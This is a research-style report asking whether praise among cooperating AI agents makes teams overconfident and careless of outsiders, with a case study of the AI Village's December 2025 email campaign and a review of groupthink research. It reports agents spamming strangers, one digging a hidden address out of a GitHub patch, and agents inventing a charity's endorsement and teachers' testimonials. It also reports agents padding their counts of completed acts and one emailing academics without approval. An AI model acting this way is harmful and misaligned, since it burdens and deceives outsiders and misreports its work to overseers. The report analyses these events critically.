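# Mutual affirmation among cooperating AI agents and their judgment of outsiders

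## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Mutual affirmation among AI agents is the repeated exchange of praise, agreement and approval between language models that work as a team, and between those models and whoever supervises them. The claim is that this makes a team overconfident and leads it to disregard people outside the conversation, such as a stranger about to receive an email or a critic whose objection the team dismisses. This claim combines several smaller ones, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for all of them. Human committees sometimes seem to go wrong in this way, which makes the claim easy to believe.

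### What an agent team is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act over many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, the software carries it out in a browser, an email account or a code editor and returns the result as text, and the model picks its next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition that the programmer Simon Willison quotes as a clear one.

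The scaffold is the software and instructions around the model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual parts: code that turns the model's output into actions, a way to feed observations back to the model, connections to tools, memory, and prompts that make the model plan before it acts. In a team, the scaffold also sets the agents' roles, the channels they use to send messages, and which steps need permission.

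One example of this arrangement is the experimental team feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how one session acts as lead, splits up the work and starts several teammates. Each teammate is a separate copy of the software with its own context window, the text it works from. Teammates write to one another through mailbox files, and the software delivers the messages automatically.

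The lead is a supervisor, meaning an agent or person that sets tasks for other agents and approves or rejects their work. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes mixed teams in which people set the goals and review the output, and a second agent often checks the first agent's work. An outsider is any person or agent who takes no part in the team's conversation but is judged by the team or affected by its actions.

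### How a message reaches the next action

A model's context is the text it is given to produce its next output. The model can draw only on this text and what it learned in training. A message from a cooperating agent enters the context alongside the goal, the instructions and the results of earlier actions, so it can change what the model does next.

Old messages can keep affecting an agent. Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how this memory works in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment whose agents share goals and a group chat, and have sent emails to strangers. Each session opens with a prompt that contains the agent's goal, recent chat and a memory file. After 40 actions the agent decides what to add to the file, and when the file grows too long the agent summarizes it. The summaries tend to keep conclusions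 and drop doubts. A compliment on Monday's plan could therefore still influence the agent on Thursday, as a note that the plan is good.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how a message from one model changes another model's answers. The receiving model was given a question and its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database layout, and answered both with and without the message. Of 2,667 cases that the receiver got right by itself, the message turned 297 (11.1%) wrong. In the worst pairing of model and test, the share was 32%. In 77 of 82 audited reversals, the receiver gave the sender's particular wrong answer, so it was copying the sender rather than just getting confused. Messages also corrected many answers that the receiver would otherwise have got wrong.

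The experiment contained no praise, though. The receiver was influenced by the message's content. Whether the label named a teammate or an "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference on the question set with enough cases to tell. The result shows that agents can influence each other through messages, including by passing on errors, but leaves open whether warmth adds to that influence.

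### Praise, agreement and approval

The word "affirmation" covers three kinds of message.

| Kind | What the sender does | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Evaluates another agent or its work positively | "This is a brilliant outreach plan." |
| Agreement | Endorses another agent's claim or plan | "Yes, she will want to hear from us." |
| Approval | Gives a supervisor's permission to go ahead | "You may send it." |

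They often arrive together, but they need not. An agent can write that a plan is beautifully argued and that it will fail. Approval can come with neither of the others: when a Claude Code teammate submits a plan to its lead, the software approves the plan on arrival and the lead never reviews it. (The teammate's edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks.)

A sensible reader also treats the three differently. Agreement is evidence if the other agent reached its view independently and is right more often than chance. Approval changes what an agent may do, whatever anyone thinks of the plan. Praise is informative only to the extent that it varies with quality, and it may hardly do so. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that helped people reflect on their lives. The agent praised participants after about half of their turns, whether they were exploring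 options, describing a hard day or typing fewer than ten words. The rate rose to 67% after they committed to something. When a participant took a position, the agent affirmed it 42 times as often as it challenged it.

Some evidence suggests that praise and agreement are separable inside models too. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter whoever it is talking to beyond what the facts warrant. They looked at praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. For each behaviour, they compared a model's internal activity when the behaviour was present and when it was absent, and took the average difference as its "direction". Then they added each direction back into the model's internal activity while it was writing.

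In the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, the push towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average, and the more affected of the other two behaviours by about 1 point. The push towards praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by less than half a point. The behaviours separated less cleanly in a small Llama model, and most of the test material was simple sums and facts. The study also covers only the praise a model gives, while the claim about teams also depends on what a model does after it receives praise.

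Praise and agreement do overlap in some cases. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) sorts praise by its target: the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). The tested models mostly praised outcomes, and calling an argument strong comes close to endorsing it. An experiment on praise between agents would have to vary the compliment while holding the endorsement fixed, which is difficult.

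Approval also needs its own evidence. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents write business reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager that could only comment and once with a manager that could send work back. The teams were otherwise the same. When the manager could send work back, the reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", and judges found them less clear and less useful. First drafts did not differ, so the change came from the revisions. The manager's power to refuse work made the writing more tentative, which does not fit a general rule that affirmation and authority make agents bold.

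That manager used its power, but others rarely do. In an Anthropic experiment, one AI agent ran a shop and a second acted as its chief executive. The Decoder reports that the executive granted requests for special customer deals eight times as often as it refused them. The shopkeeper can learn very little from such a supervisor's permission about whether a deal is good.

### The claim as a chain

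Spelled out, the claim has six links:

1. Praise accumulates. Agents compliment one another's work, and the compliments stay in their contexts and memory files.
2. Each model becomes less careful. It checks less, or shows overconfidence: certainty, stated or acted on, that exceeds its actual rate of being right.
3. Doubts go unspoken. A model that would have objected on its own shows conformity, which means that it changes its answer to match the other members and not because of new evidence.
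4. The group's position hardens. Psychologists use the term group polarization for the shift of a group, after discussion, further in the direction its members already leaned.
5. The team misjudges outsiders or forgets them.
6. The team acts, and the email goes out.

In Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, which connects several of these links in people, the wish for unanimity in a close-knit group overrides realistic appraisal. Researchers often study the third and fourth links in models through multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. Assigned dissent, a remedy aimed mainly at the third link, gives one member the role of arguing against the group's preferred option. One of Anthropic's sample requests for a Claude Code team includes a teammate "playing devil's advocate".

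The full chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the six links held in four cases out of five, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold in about a quarter of cases. The later links can also occur without the earlier ones, since a team can forget an outsider even if its members never praised each other. Direct evidence would come from an experiment that kept the agents, the task and the facts the same, varied only the praise between the agents, and measured how they then treated outsiders. No such experiment seems to exist, and the available evidence concerns single links.

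### One email and three errors

An invented example makes the fifth and sixth links more exact. A team of agents has written a free program for scheduling volunteers, and it considers emailing the coordinator of a food bank, who has never heard of it. Let the benefit be 1 if the email is welcome. Let the cost be 4 if it is unwelcome, since it wastes the coordinator's time and uses up some of her patience with the next stranger who writes. If *p* is the chance that the email is welcome, sending it is justified only if

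*p* > 4(1 − *p*), that is, *p* > 0.8.

Suppose the true chance is 0.6. The expected value of sending is then 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1, so the team should leave her alone. The team can get this wrong in three ways.

The team may overestimate *p*. If it puts the chance at 0.85, it expects 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = +0.25 from the email and sends it. Over a hundred such emails, it would expect a net gain of 25 but cause a net loss of 100.

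It may instead have *p* right but give too little weight to the burden on the coordinator. If it counts an unwelcome email as −1, the sum becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the email goes out even though every agent on the team knows she may well not want it.

The agents may also fail to consider her time at all. Then there is no threshold, and any chance of a welcome is reason enough to write. The transcript would differ from one showing the second error because no message would mention her time, even to dismiss it as unimportant.

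Two smaller errors can together reverse a decision. A team that estimates *p* at 0.75 and the loss at 2 expects +0.25 and sends, although either error alone would have left the expected value negative.

Most experiments on overconfidence measure something like the first error. These experiments and the remedies that follow from them have little bearing on the other two. A perfectly calibrated team, one whose 60% predictions come true 60% of the time, would still send this email if it ignored the burden on the coordinator.

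### What else could produce the same email

At least four other explanations lead to an unwelcome email without any help from praise.

The first is a badly specified goal. A team told to contact as many organizations as it can has a reason to write to the food bank but no reason to consider the coordinator's time, so the third error is built into its instructions. Agachan and colleagues cite the largest study of failures in agent teams, in which researchers traced most breakdowns to poor specification and misalignment between agents, not to a lack of supervision. An experimenter could separate this explanation from praise by rewriting the goal and leaving the compliments in place.

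Models can also share a weakness. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, which arises while agents interact. Agents built on the same or similar models can fail on the same input without any contact. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to predict, before any work began, whether an agent would succeed at each of 100 programming tasks. The three models gave the same verdict on 87% of the tasks without communicating, and only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. Someone who saw only the verdicts might have attributed the agreement to conformity.

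Missing feedback is a third possible explanation. A coordinator who deletes an email sends nothing back, so nothing corrects the team's estimate of *p*. Kozobarich notes that agents on complex, open-ended tasks often have no score to check and make up their own signs of success. Missing feedback and mutual affirmation may also work together, since a team that can't see its results may have only colleagues' praise as feedback.

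The last explanation is that a single agent would have done the same alone. Reid and colleagues treat the single agent as the baseline for judging any team, and single agents are already overconfident. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished code with no teammates to encourage it and predicted success 77% of the time on average, but the true rate was 22%. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research, one agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its program was scoring about 17 against a baseline of 3,395. Bad emails from a team are therefore weak evidence about mutual affirmation until someone gives one agent the same task, tools and address book and counts the bad emails it sends.

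## The AI Village emails to strangers

The best-known case of an agent team bothering strangers took place in the AI Village between 22 and 26 December 2025. Ten agents had the goal of doing "random acts of kindness", and several spent much of the week sending thank-you emails to programmers, teachers, charities and craft bloggers. Some recipients complained, one of them very publicly, and the staff banned unsolicited email. An online commenter then suggested that constant positive feedback had kept the agents from considering how people might react, which applies the claim about mutual affirmation to a real event.

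The nonprofit Sage runs the Village and publishes its records on the site AI Digest. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the staff's opening message word for word, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the day-by-day story beneath it, which carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) is a better source for Christmas Day because it draws on the raw transcripts.

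### Counting acts of kindness

Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, set the goal in the group chat. The agents had until the end of the week to perform "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could between them, for a variety of people. An act would count only once the agents had confirmation that the person appreciated it. Binksmith advised them to try many different things in parallel instead of all working on the same one.

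Within minutes they had divided up the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in AI, Claude Opus 4.5 would email the maintainers of free software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs. The story gives these figures:

| Date | Emails or acts |
|---|---|
| 22 December | Haiku 24, Opus 11 |
| 23 December | Haiku 31, a Claude Sonnet agent 14, Opus 12 |
| 24 December | 118 "verified acts" over three days |
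| 25 December | 157 acts in total |

The last two totals appear in passages about Haiku and may cover only Haiku. If so, the three Claude agents together had sent nearly 200 emails. That fits the "hundreds" in AI Digest's headline summary better than a total of 157 for the whole team.

The agents carefully checked that each email had been sent, using a procedure they called "Law M". After clicking Send, an agent looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice, checked that the number of emails in the Sent folder had risen by one, and found the new email at the top. These steps couldn't show that anyone appreciated the email, which was the only confirmation the goal required. GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, a charity that teaches research computing, under a subject line ending "no reply needed", which was considerate but discouraged the reply that would have made the email count.

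The agents celebrated as they worked. One wrote "Phase 1 COMPLETE: All 9 Teammates Now Appreciated!" after thanking its fellow agents, although the goal concerned humans.

Few people wrote back. According to the story, the agents interpreted the silence hopefully, and when Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business, replied warmly, they took it as validation. But suppose that one pleased recipient in ten writes back (an invented rate). If 60% of the 157 recipients had been pleased, about nine warm replies should have arrived. One warm reply suggests the share was nearer 6%. This estimate is rough, since some people were surely away at Christmas, but one friendly reply out of 157 was no reason to continue.

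### The email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day, Opus emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. The messages that Willison recovered show how it did this.

At 18:37 UTC Opus reported that it had found Pike's address. It had added ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. Its computer sessions kept ending before it finished, so it posted progress notes. By 18:39 it had typed the subject line, and by 18:42 six paragraphs on Pike's career. At 18:43 it announced "Act #3 COMPLETE", with Christmas trees, a list of Pike's achievements and a full set of Law M ticks. The other two acts that morning were emails to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the language C#, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. All three emails went out within half an hour.

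Nothing in these messages concerns whether Pike would want the email. Opus had gathered facts about his work but apparently not about his views on AI. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* describes him as a sceptic about language models. Opus proposed Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds or Ken Thompson for its next act of kindness. If AI Digest's account is right, Haiku had already written to Eich and Torvalds the day before.

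Pike posted the email on Bluesky about four hours after it arrived. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote. He was angry mostly at the AI industry, for its spending and its damage to the environment, and at being thanked for simple software by one of its products. A single, carefully chosen email from an AI might well have provoked the same post.

Others objected to the practice itself. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the user da_grift_shift listed educators, charities and after-school programmes among the recipients and linked to examples from that day's run. In a thread that suralind started there, another user objected that the sender hands the writing to a machine because it isn't worth a person's time, then expects a person to read it.

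### Complaints and new rules

Van Rossum replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, a developer known for his work on the web library React, asked Opus to tell the whole Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and to confirm that it had raised the subject.

The timing of these complaints helps establish whether the agents carried on after people had objected. AI Digest's story dates them to 18:10 on Christmas Day. That can hardly be right for van Rossum's complaint, since Opus logged its email to him at 18:28. An agent also wrote that the two complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced at 18:00 on 26 December. The agents therefore probably found the complaints on the 26th, about ten minutes after the ban, and Opus had probably not seen them when it wrote to Pike.

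Binksmith barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. They stopped immediately and began preparing contributions to other people's software projects. At 18:37 Binksmith also banned unrequested GitHub contributions and comments. The agents then wrote an internal guide to "consent-centric kindness", in which GPT-5.1 described kindness that nobody can decline as "just pressure with a smile". When a community member suggested a website where people could ask for help, the agents built a prototype within hours and requested approval to launch it, but did not receive it that day.

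Willison argued that the mistake was letting agents email strangers without human review, whatever the emails contained. Binksmith replied on Twitter that the staff should probably have changed the prompt sooner, and that people had reacted more negatively than the staff would have predicted. Willison conceded that taking away the agents' email accounts would not have been enough, since an agent with a browser can sign up for a new one.

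The staff later went further. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that, by June 2026, agents had to submit the recipient and text of any outreach for approval, and the staff allowed it only if it offered the recipient substantial value. Binksmith's reason is that agents often overestimate this value "or fail to take it into account at all". These are the first and third errors in the food bank example.

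Not every agent followed the lesson of December. According to AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, another model-written profile, in 2026 Haiku emailed famous academics about a planned workshop without asking for approval and had to be told to stop.

### The emails of the autumn

AI Village agents had emailed strangers before December. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published on 21 November 2025, describes two weeks in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

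One set of emails promoted an online tool for checking whether a person qualifies for benefits. Only the charity Heifer International answered, declining once to Claude Opus 4.1 and once to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 understood that it had been rejected, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach". It told the other agents that the charity had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof". The others repeated the claim, which became more exaggerated from email to email. In one version a senior director had tested the tool, and in another Heifer had fully adopted it. Kozobarich found that the agents had by then written the supposed endorsement into memory as an essential part of future outreach. They eventually told prospects that the tool had cut Heifer's manual screening time by 90%.

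This is better evidence than the kindness emails that a team can misread an outsider. The outsider had clearly said no, but one agent mistakenly reported her answer as a yes, and its teammates then used that claim. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both its own correct note of the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim, yet Opus 4.1 still wrote to others that Heifer was "deploying globally". In this report's terms, though, the agents were agreeing with a claim rather than praising one another.

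The second set of emails promoted a daily puzzle game. No teammate had supplied false information to start from this time, but the emails still became inaccurate, typically after the first five to ten. Haiku claimed that major healthcare organizations had deployed the game, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials from teachers. Each agent seems able to embellish by itself when it writes many similar sales emails in a row.

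The agents also behaved differently, despite sharing the same Village and goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all of them truthful. GPT-5 also wrote seven, but they included made-up endorsements like the Claudes'. A shared friendly atmosphere cannot by itself explain why one agent wrote a few accurate emails while others tried to send dozens of false ones.

Nor were the agents alone in overlooking the recipients. The November article is about truthfulness. An early version, which Willison quotes, even joked that the agents' invented addresses "protect us". He thought this missed the point, which was that real people were getting unsolicited email at all. The staff had read the emails with no AI teammates complimenting them, and they too left the ban until December. (They have since added a note to the article saying that agents may no longer send unsolicited emails.)

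### Whether praise explains it

According to the commenter, the thought "humans might hate hearing from me" was unlikely to occur to the agents because they work in a setup with a lot of positive feedback about their involvement, from both humans and other models. This is a modest version of the claim, because it requires only that praise keep the agents from considering one possibility, not that it make them overconfident or silence dissent.

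The part about humans looks weak, because people hardly gave the agents a constant stream of encouragement. Binksmith explains that viewers could write in the group chat only between April and August 2025. The two busiest known senders joined after that, Haiku in October and Opus 4.5 in late November. The staff send an opening message and perhaps one to four more in a week. Opus did get some encouragement, since Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that its newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week.

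The part about other models is harder to judge. Agents in the Village do compliment one another, and they rarely refuse requests. By AI Digest's count, Haiku accepted 97% of its teammates' requests over its time there and Opus 96%, but accepting a task is not praise. One reader in suralind's thread had the impression that the event log was "corporate-cult-ish". The messages Willison published about the Pike email contain no compliments from other agents, and all the enthusiasm in them is Opus's. But he had searched the transcripts for Pike's name, so he would have missed earlier praise that didn't mention Pike.

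Approved researchers could now check this with AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains about 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries, with timestamps. They could count the compliments each agent received before each email and see whether those counts predict the next email. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the data. The 2026 analyses listed there cover subjects including persuasion, deception and fundraising, but none appears to include this count. Even a strong correlation would not show that compliments cause emails, because a busy hour in the chat would produce more of both.

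The wording of the goal explains more, though not everything. The goal was to do as many acts of kindness as possible, and the agents numbered their emails and reported totals. But the goal also excluded unconfirmed acts, so 157 emails and one warm reply counted as roughly one. The agents were maximizing a version of the goal that they could verify by themselves.

Opus later ran up totals again in work that involved no strangers. AI Digest's profile *Claude Opus 4.5*, also model-written, describes it producing thousands of numbered "fragments" of reflection a day. Under a goal about beating games, it automated up to 75,000 arithmetic exercises a day until Binksmith told it that the exercises counted for almost nothing. The profile concludes that Opus counts when "left alone with a counter." A habit of running up totals explains both the emails and the arithmetic, while forgetting about outsiders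 explains only the emails. Teammates' applause, which was available in both cases, could still have reinforced the habit.

Late feedback also contributed to the problem. Most recipients never answered, and the agents seem to have seen the two sharp complaints only after the ban. Their quick change of course shows that they could still be corrected despite the praise. It does not show that they would have listened to outsiders, because the complaints reached them together with an instruction from the person who sets their goals. They first replaced the emails by sending strangers unrequested code, which suggests that they had understood the rule better than the reason for it.

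Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". The staff ran the kindness goal once, with the whole team and the ordinary chat. They have given some other goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole Village, and they have rerun a gaming contest without shared information in the chat. They could run similar tests of the emails, using dummy inboxes instead of real people. One test would give Binksmith's message to a single agent, another would keep the team but filter compliments out of the chat, and a third would keep the compliments but replace "as many as you can" with a request for one act that somebody really wanted. If praise was the main cause, the filter should reduce the number of emails per agent and the new wording should have little effect. If the agents were mainly trying to raise their count of kind acts, the new wording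 should reduce the number, the filter should have little effect, and the single agent should send about as many emails as each team member did.

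## Groupthink and the evidence on close-knit human groups

The suggestion that friendly teammates kept the Village agents from thinking about strangers resembles a theory that psychologists have tested on people for half a century. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, proposed the theory of groupthink in a 1971 article, *Groupthink*, and expanded it in books in 1972 and 1982. The article's main principle was that the more friendliness and team spirit there is among policymakers, the greater the danger that they stop thinking critically and take "irrational and dehumanizing actions" against outsiders. Like the claim about the agents, this principle links warmth inside a team to harm outside it. Later tests have given it little support. Leaders who push their own plan damage decisions more reliably than friendship does, and there is little evidence about harm to outsiders.

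### Janis's theory

Janis thought that groupthink begins with reassurance. People who share responsibility for grave decisions doubt themselves, especially after setbacks, and they protect their self-esteem by supporting one another. They go easy on their colleagues' ideas, "even in their own thinking". Janis distinguished this from fear of punishment. He wrote that a member who feels accepted has less reason to fear objecting, but may grow so attached to the group's unity that he stops looking for objections.

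*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full model of groupthink. Cohesion, the strength of the bonds that hold a group together, is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient, and other conditions make it likely. Some concern the organization: the group has little contact with outside advisers, its leader promotes a preferred plan, its members have similar backgrounds, and it has no methodical way of making decisions. Others concern the situation, such as a threat from outside, a recent failure, or a choice in which every option seems morally wrong. Under these conditions the members seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms.

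| Symptom | What members do | Nearest part of the claim about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Become too optimistic and take extreme risks | Overconfidence |
| Rationalization | Explain away warnings | Overconfidence |
| Belief in the group's morality | Ignore the ethical consequences of decisions | Forgetting outsiders |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | See opponents as too evil, weak or stupid to take seriously | Misjudging outsiders |
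| Pressure on dissenters | Push doubters to conform | Unspoken doubts |
| Self-censorship | Keep their own doubts quiet | Unspoken doubts |
| Illusion of unanimity | Take silence for agreement | Unspoken doubts |
| Mindguards | Shield the leader and colleagues from unwelcome information | Unspoken doubts |

In the model, these symptoms lead to seven defects. The group considers too few alternatives and too few objectives, does not re-examine the plan it prefers or the ones it rejected, gathers little information, favours facts that suit it and makes no contingency plans.

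### The Bay of Pigs and the choice of cases

Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961 a brigade of Cuban exiles, organized by the CIA, landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated it within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had assumed that the United States could hide its part in the invasion, that obsolete bombers would destroy Castro's air force, and that a small brigade could hold a beachhead. None of them challenged the CIA's view that Castro was weak. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, had objected strongly in a memorandum but asked only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told Schlesinger at a party that the president had made up his mind and that Schlesinger should not push the matter further. When the president asked each adviser for a vote, he passed over Schlesinger.

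Little in this story involves praise. Janis mostly describes advisers deferring to a president who let the CIA rebut each doubt as soon as somebody raised it. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that Clark McCauley, a psychologist who re-examined Janis's cases in 1989, concluded that the advisers had gone along with the plan in public without privately accepting it. This is quite different from Janis's idea of groupthink, in which members are too comfortable together to see a plan's flaws.

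The way Janis chose his cases also weakens them as evidence. He started with famous failures and searched the records for signs of groupthink, and he had only two successes to compare them with, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Finding cohesive groups behind several disasters is weak evidence that cohesion causes bad decisions if such groups are just as common behind good ones, and they may well be. McCauley examined eight decisions, two of them free of groupthink, and judged that cohesive groups had made all eight.

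The missile crisis is especially awkward for a theory about friendship, because almost the same people handled it as had approved the Bay of Pigs. Janis credits the changes that Kennedy made to the group's procedures. (The advisers had also just lived through a humiliating failure, which may have done as much.)

### Friendship and leadership in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid these problems by creating close and looser groups and giving both the same decision to make. In 1977 Matie Flowers assembled four-person groups of friends or strangers, trained their leaders to be directive or open, and asked them to solve a struggling school's problems. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but friendship made no difference. In 1985 Carrie Leana compared strangers with students who had worked together for 15 weeks and found that the strangers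 held back more information.

Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies, including these two, and found weak or no support for an effect of cohesion but fairly consistent support for an effect of leadership. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rated ten historical political decisions. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted the urge to agree, while cohesion predicted it only weakly.

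Cohesion may look harmless because the word covers both members' liking for one another and their commitment to the task. Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their data hinted at harm where cohesion rested on members' liking for one another, rather than on commitment to the task or pride in the group, and where the group was large. Paul Bernthal and Chester Insko had made a similar distinction in *Cohesiveness without Groupthink* (1993). They found that groups whose members were more committed to the task than to one another reported fewer symptoms of groupthink. Members may fail to notice their own groupthink, so these reports are weaker evidence than the quality of a decision would be. But Mullen and Copper, in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, also found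 that commitment to the task accounted for most of the modest benefit that cohesion brings to performance in general.

### Cohesion under threat

Most of these experiments put little pressure on anyone, although Janis thought that groupthink arose under stress. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) therefore added a threat in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. They gave 60 groups of three students a problem about a factory line where an ageing worker kept falling behind. Two coders scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers, which the instructions ruled out, earned a 1, and rotating everyone hourly so that work never piled up earned a 7.

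To create cohesion, the experimenters gave some groups name tags with a group name and five minutes to list what the members had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they told some groups that a camera was filming them and that recordings of badly functioning groups would go into training classes. The average scores were as follows:

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
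| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

The cohesive groups did much worse than the others under threat. Without threat, they did better, but that difference could have been due to chance. The combination of cohesion and threat explains about 14% of the variation in scores left after accounting for each factor separately, which psychologists would usually call a large effect.

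The cohesive groups also rated their solutions as less risky, at 2.20 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale, whether or not they faced a threat. Under threat, they therefore felt safer about worse solutions, which is the closest laboratory result to the overconfidence in the claim about agents. Reluctance to object does not explain this, because their members felt more comfortable raising objections than members of the other groups did. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the less cohesive groups had just spent five minutes thinking about their differences. That exercise may have improved their solutions under threat, which would produce the same gap in quality even if closeness did no harm.

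A further experiment suggests why threat matters. This time, Turner and colleagues gave name tags to all 41 groups. Groups without a threat averaged 3.66 and threatened groups 2.17. A third set averaged 3.68. They faced the same threat while music played, and the experimenters told them the music would probably hurt their performance. The music had made no difference in a pretest, but it gave the groups something to blame. Turner and colleagues concluded that threatened groups had been protecting their image, and that having an excuse made this unnecessary. The members were presumably just as close with the music on, so closeness alone can't have caused the poor decisions.

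Perceived threat may impair a group's problem-solving even when cohesion does not rise. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* describes 31 groups of male students in a simulated conflict with other groups. Large increases in perceived threat went with poorer problem-solving, whether cohesion had risen or stayed the same.

### Outsiders, and the theory as a whole

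Few researchers have tested whether close groups think worse of outsiders. Turner and colleagues didn't examine this, because their factory problem involved no opposing group. Tetlock tested it in 1979 by comparing public statements by leaders involved in three decisions that Janis considered failures and two that he considered successes. In the failures, the leaders described policy in simpler terms and spoke more positively about the United States and its allies, but not more negatively about their opponents.

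This is weak evidence against the idea that warmth towards one's own side brings hostility to the other. Tetlock himself suspected that public statements were too crude a measure. Such statements would also not reveal cases in which a leader had forgotten about somebody, as the team might forget the food bank coordinator.

A small piece of evidence supports Janis. Esser reports that when Moorhead and Montanari gave a groupthink questionnaire to 197 people in the 1980s, answers about invulnerability clustered with negative views of outsiders. Overconfidence and a low opinion of outsiders may therefore go together, but the clustering doesn't show which comes first or whether friendliness produces either. However, cohesive groups in the same research reported less self-censorship.

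The groupthink model as a whole has done badly in tests. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in one experiment. Only two held, and seven significant results ran in the opposite direction, according to Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so two successes are little better than chance, but seven reversals are too many to dismiss. The symptoms are also hard to measure. In another study, of 284 people, answers to questions about the same symptom were so weakly related that the reliability of the eight scales ranged from .02 to .46, where 1 is perfect.

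Psychologists disagree about what to conclude. Aldag thinks groupthink theory survives because it makes a good story, and that people now apply it to almost any bad decision. Esser thought it was too early to accept or discard the theory. In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), Robert Baron argued that the symptoms are common in ordinary groups, even without a crisis or close friendship, wherever members identify with the group, know what it tends to think and doubt their own judgment. If so, comparisons between close and loose groups would find little difference because both have the problem. Baron's view implies a problem for teams in general, but it gives no more reason to blame warmth than Aldag's does.

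### Flattery and belief in the group's ability

None of these experiments varied praise. The nearest evidence comes from a study of chief executives, *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011). Executives whose managers and board members often both flattered them and echoed their opinions rated their own judgment and leadership more highly, and were less likely to change strategy when the company did poorly.

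The amount of flattery seems small. Over twelve months, colleagues and close subordinates admitted to an average of 3.64 compliments that slightly exaggerated the executive's strategic insight, according to Social Science Space (2013). The agent described earlier that praised people after about half of their turns would give that many compliments in eight turns, though such frequent praise may carry less weight.

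*Flattery Can Lead You Nowhere* (Roberto, 2012) explains that flattery appeared to contribute to poor company performance only indirectly, by raising the executive's self-confidence, which made a change of course less likely. Heavily flattered executives with a long run of poor results were also as much as 64% more likely to be dismissed, according to the Kellogg School of Management, where Stern worked. If the usual chance of dismissal were 10% (an invented figure), that would raise it to about 16%.

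This supports the early part of the claim, in which praise makes its recipient less responsive to bad news. The evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because self-assured executives who dislike changing course may attract flatterers. Park and colleagues note that high-status executives are attractive targets for flattery. The results also cover flattery and echoed opinions together, so compliments alone may have less effect.

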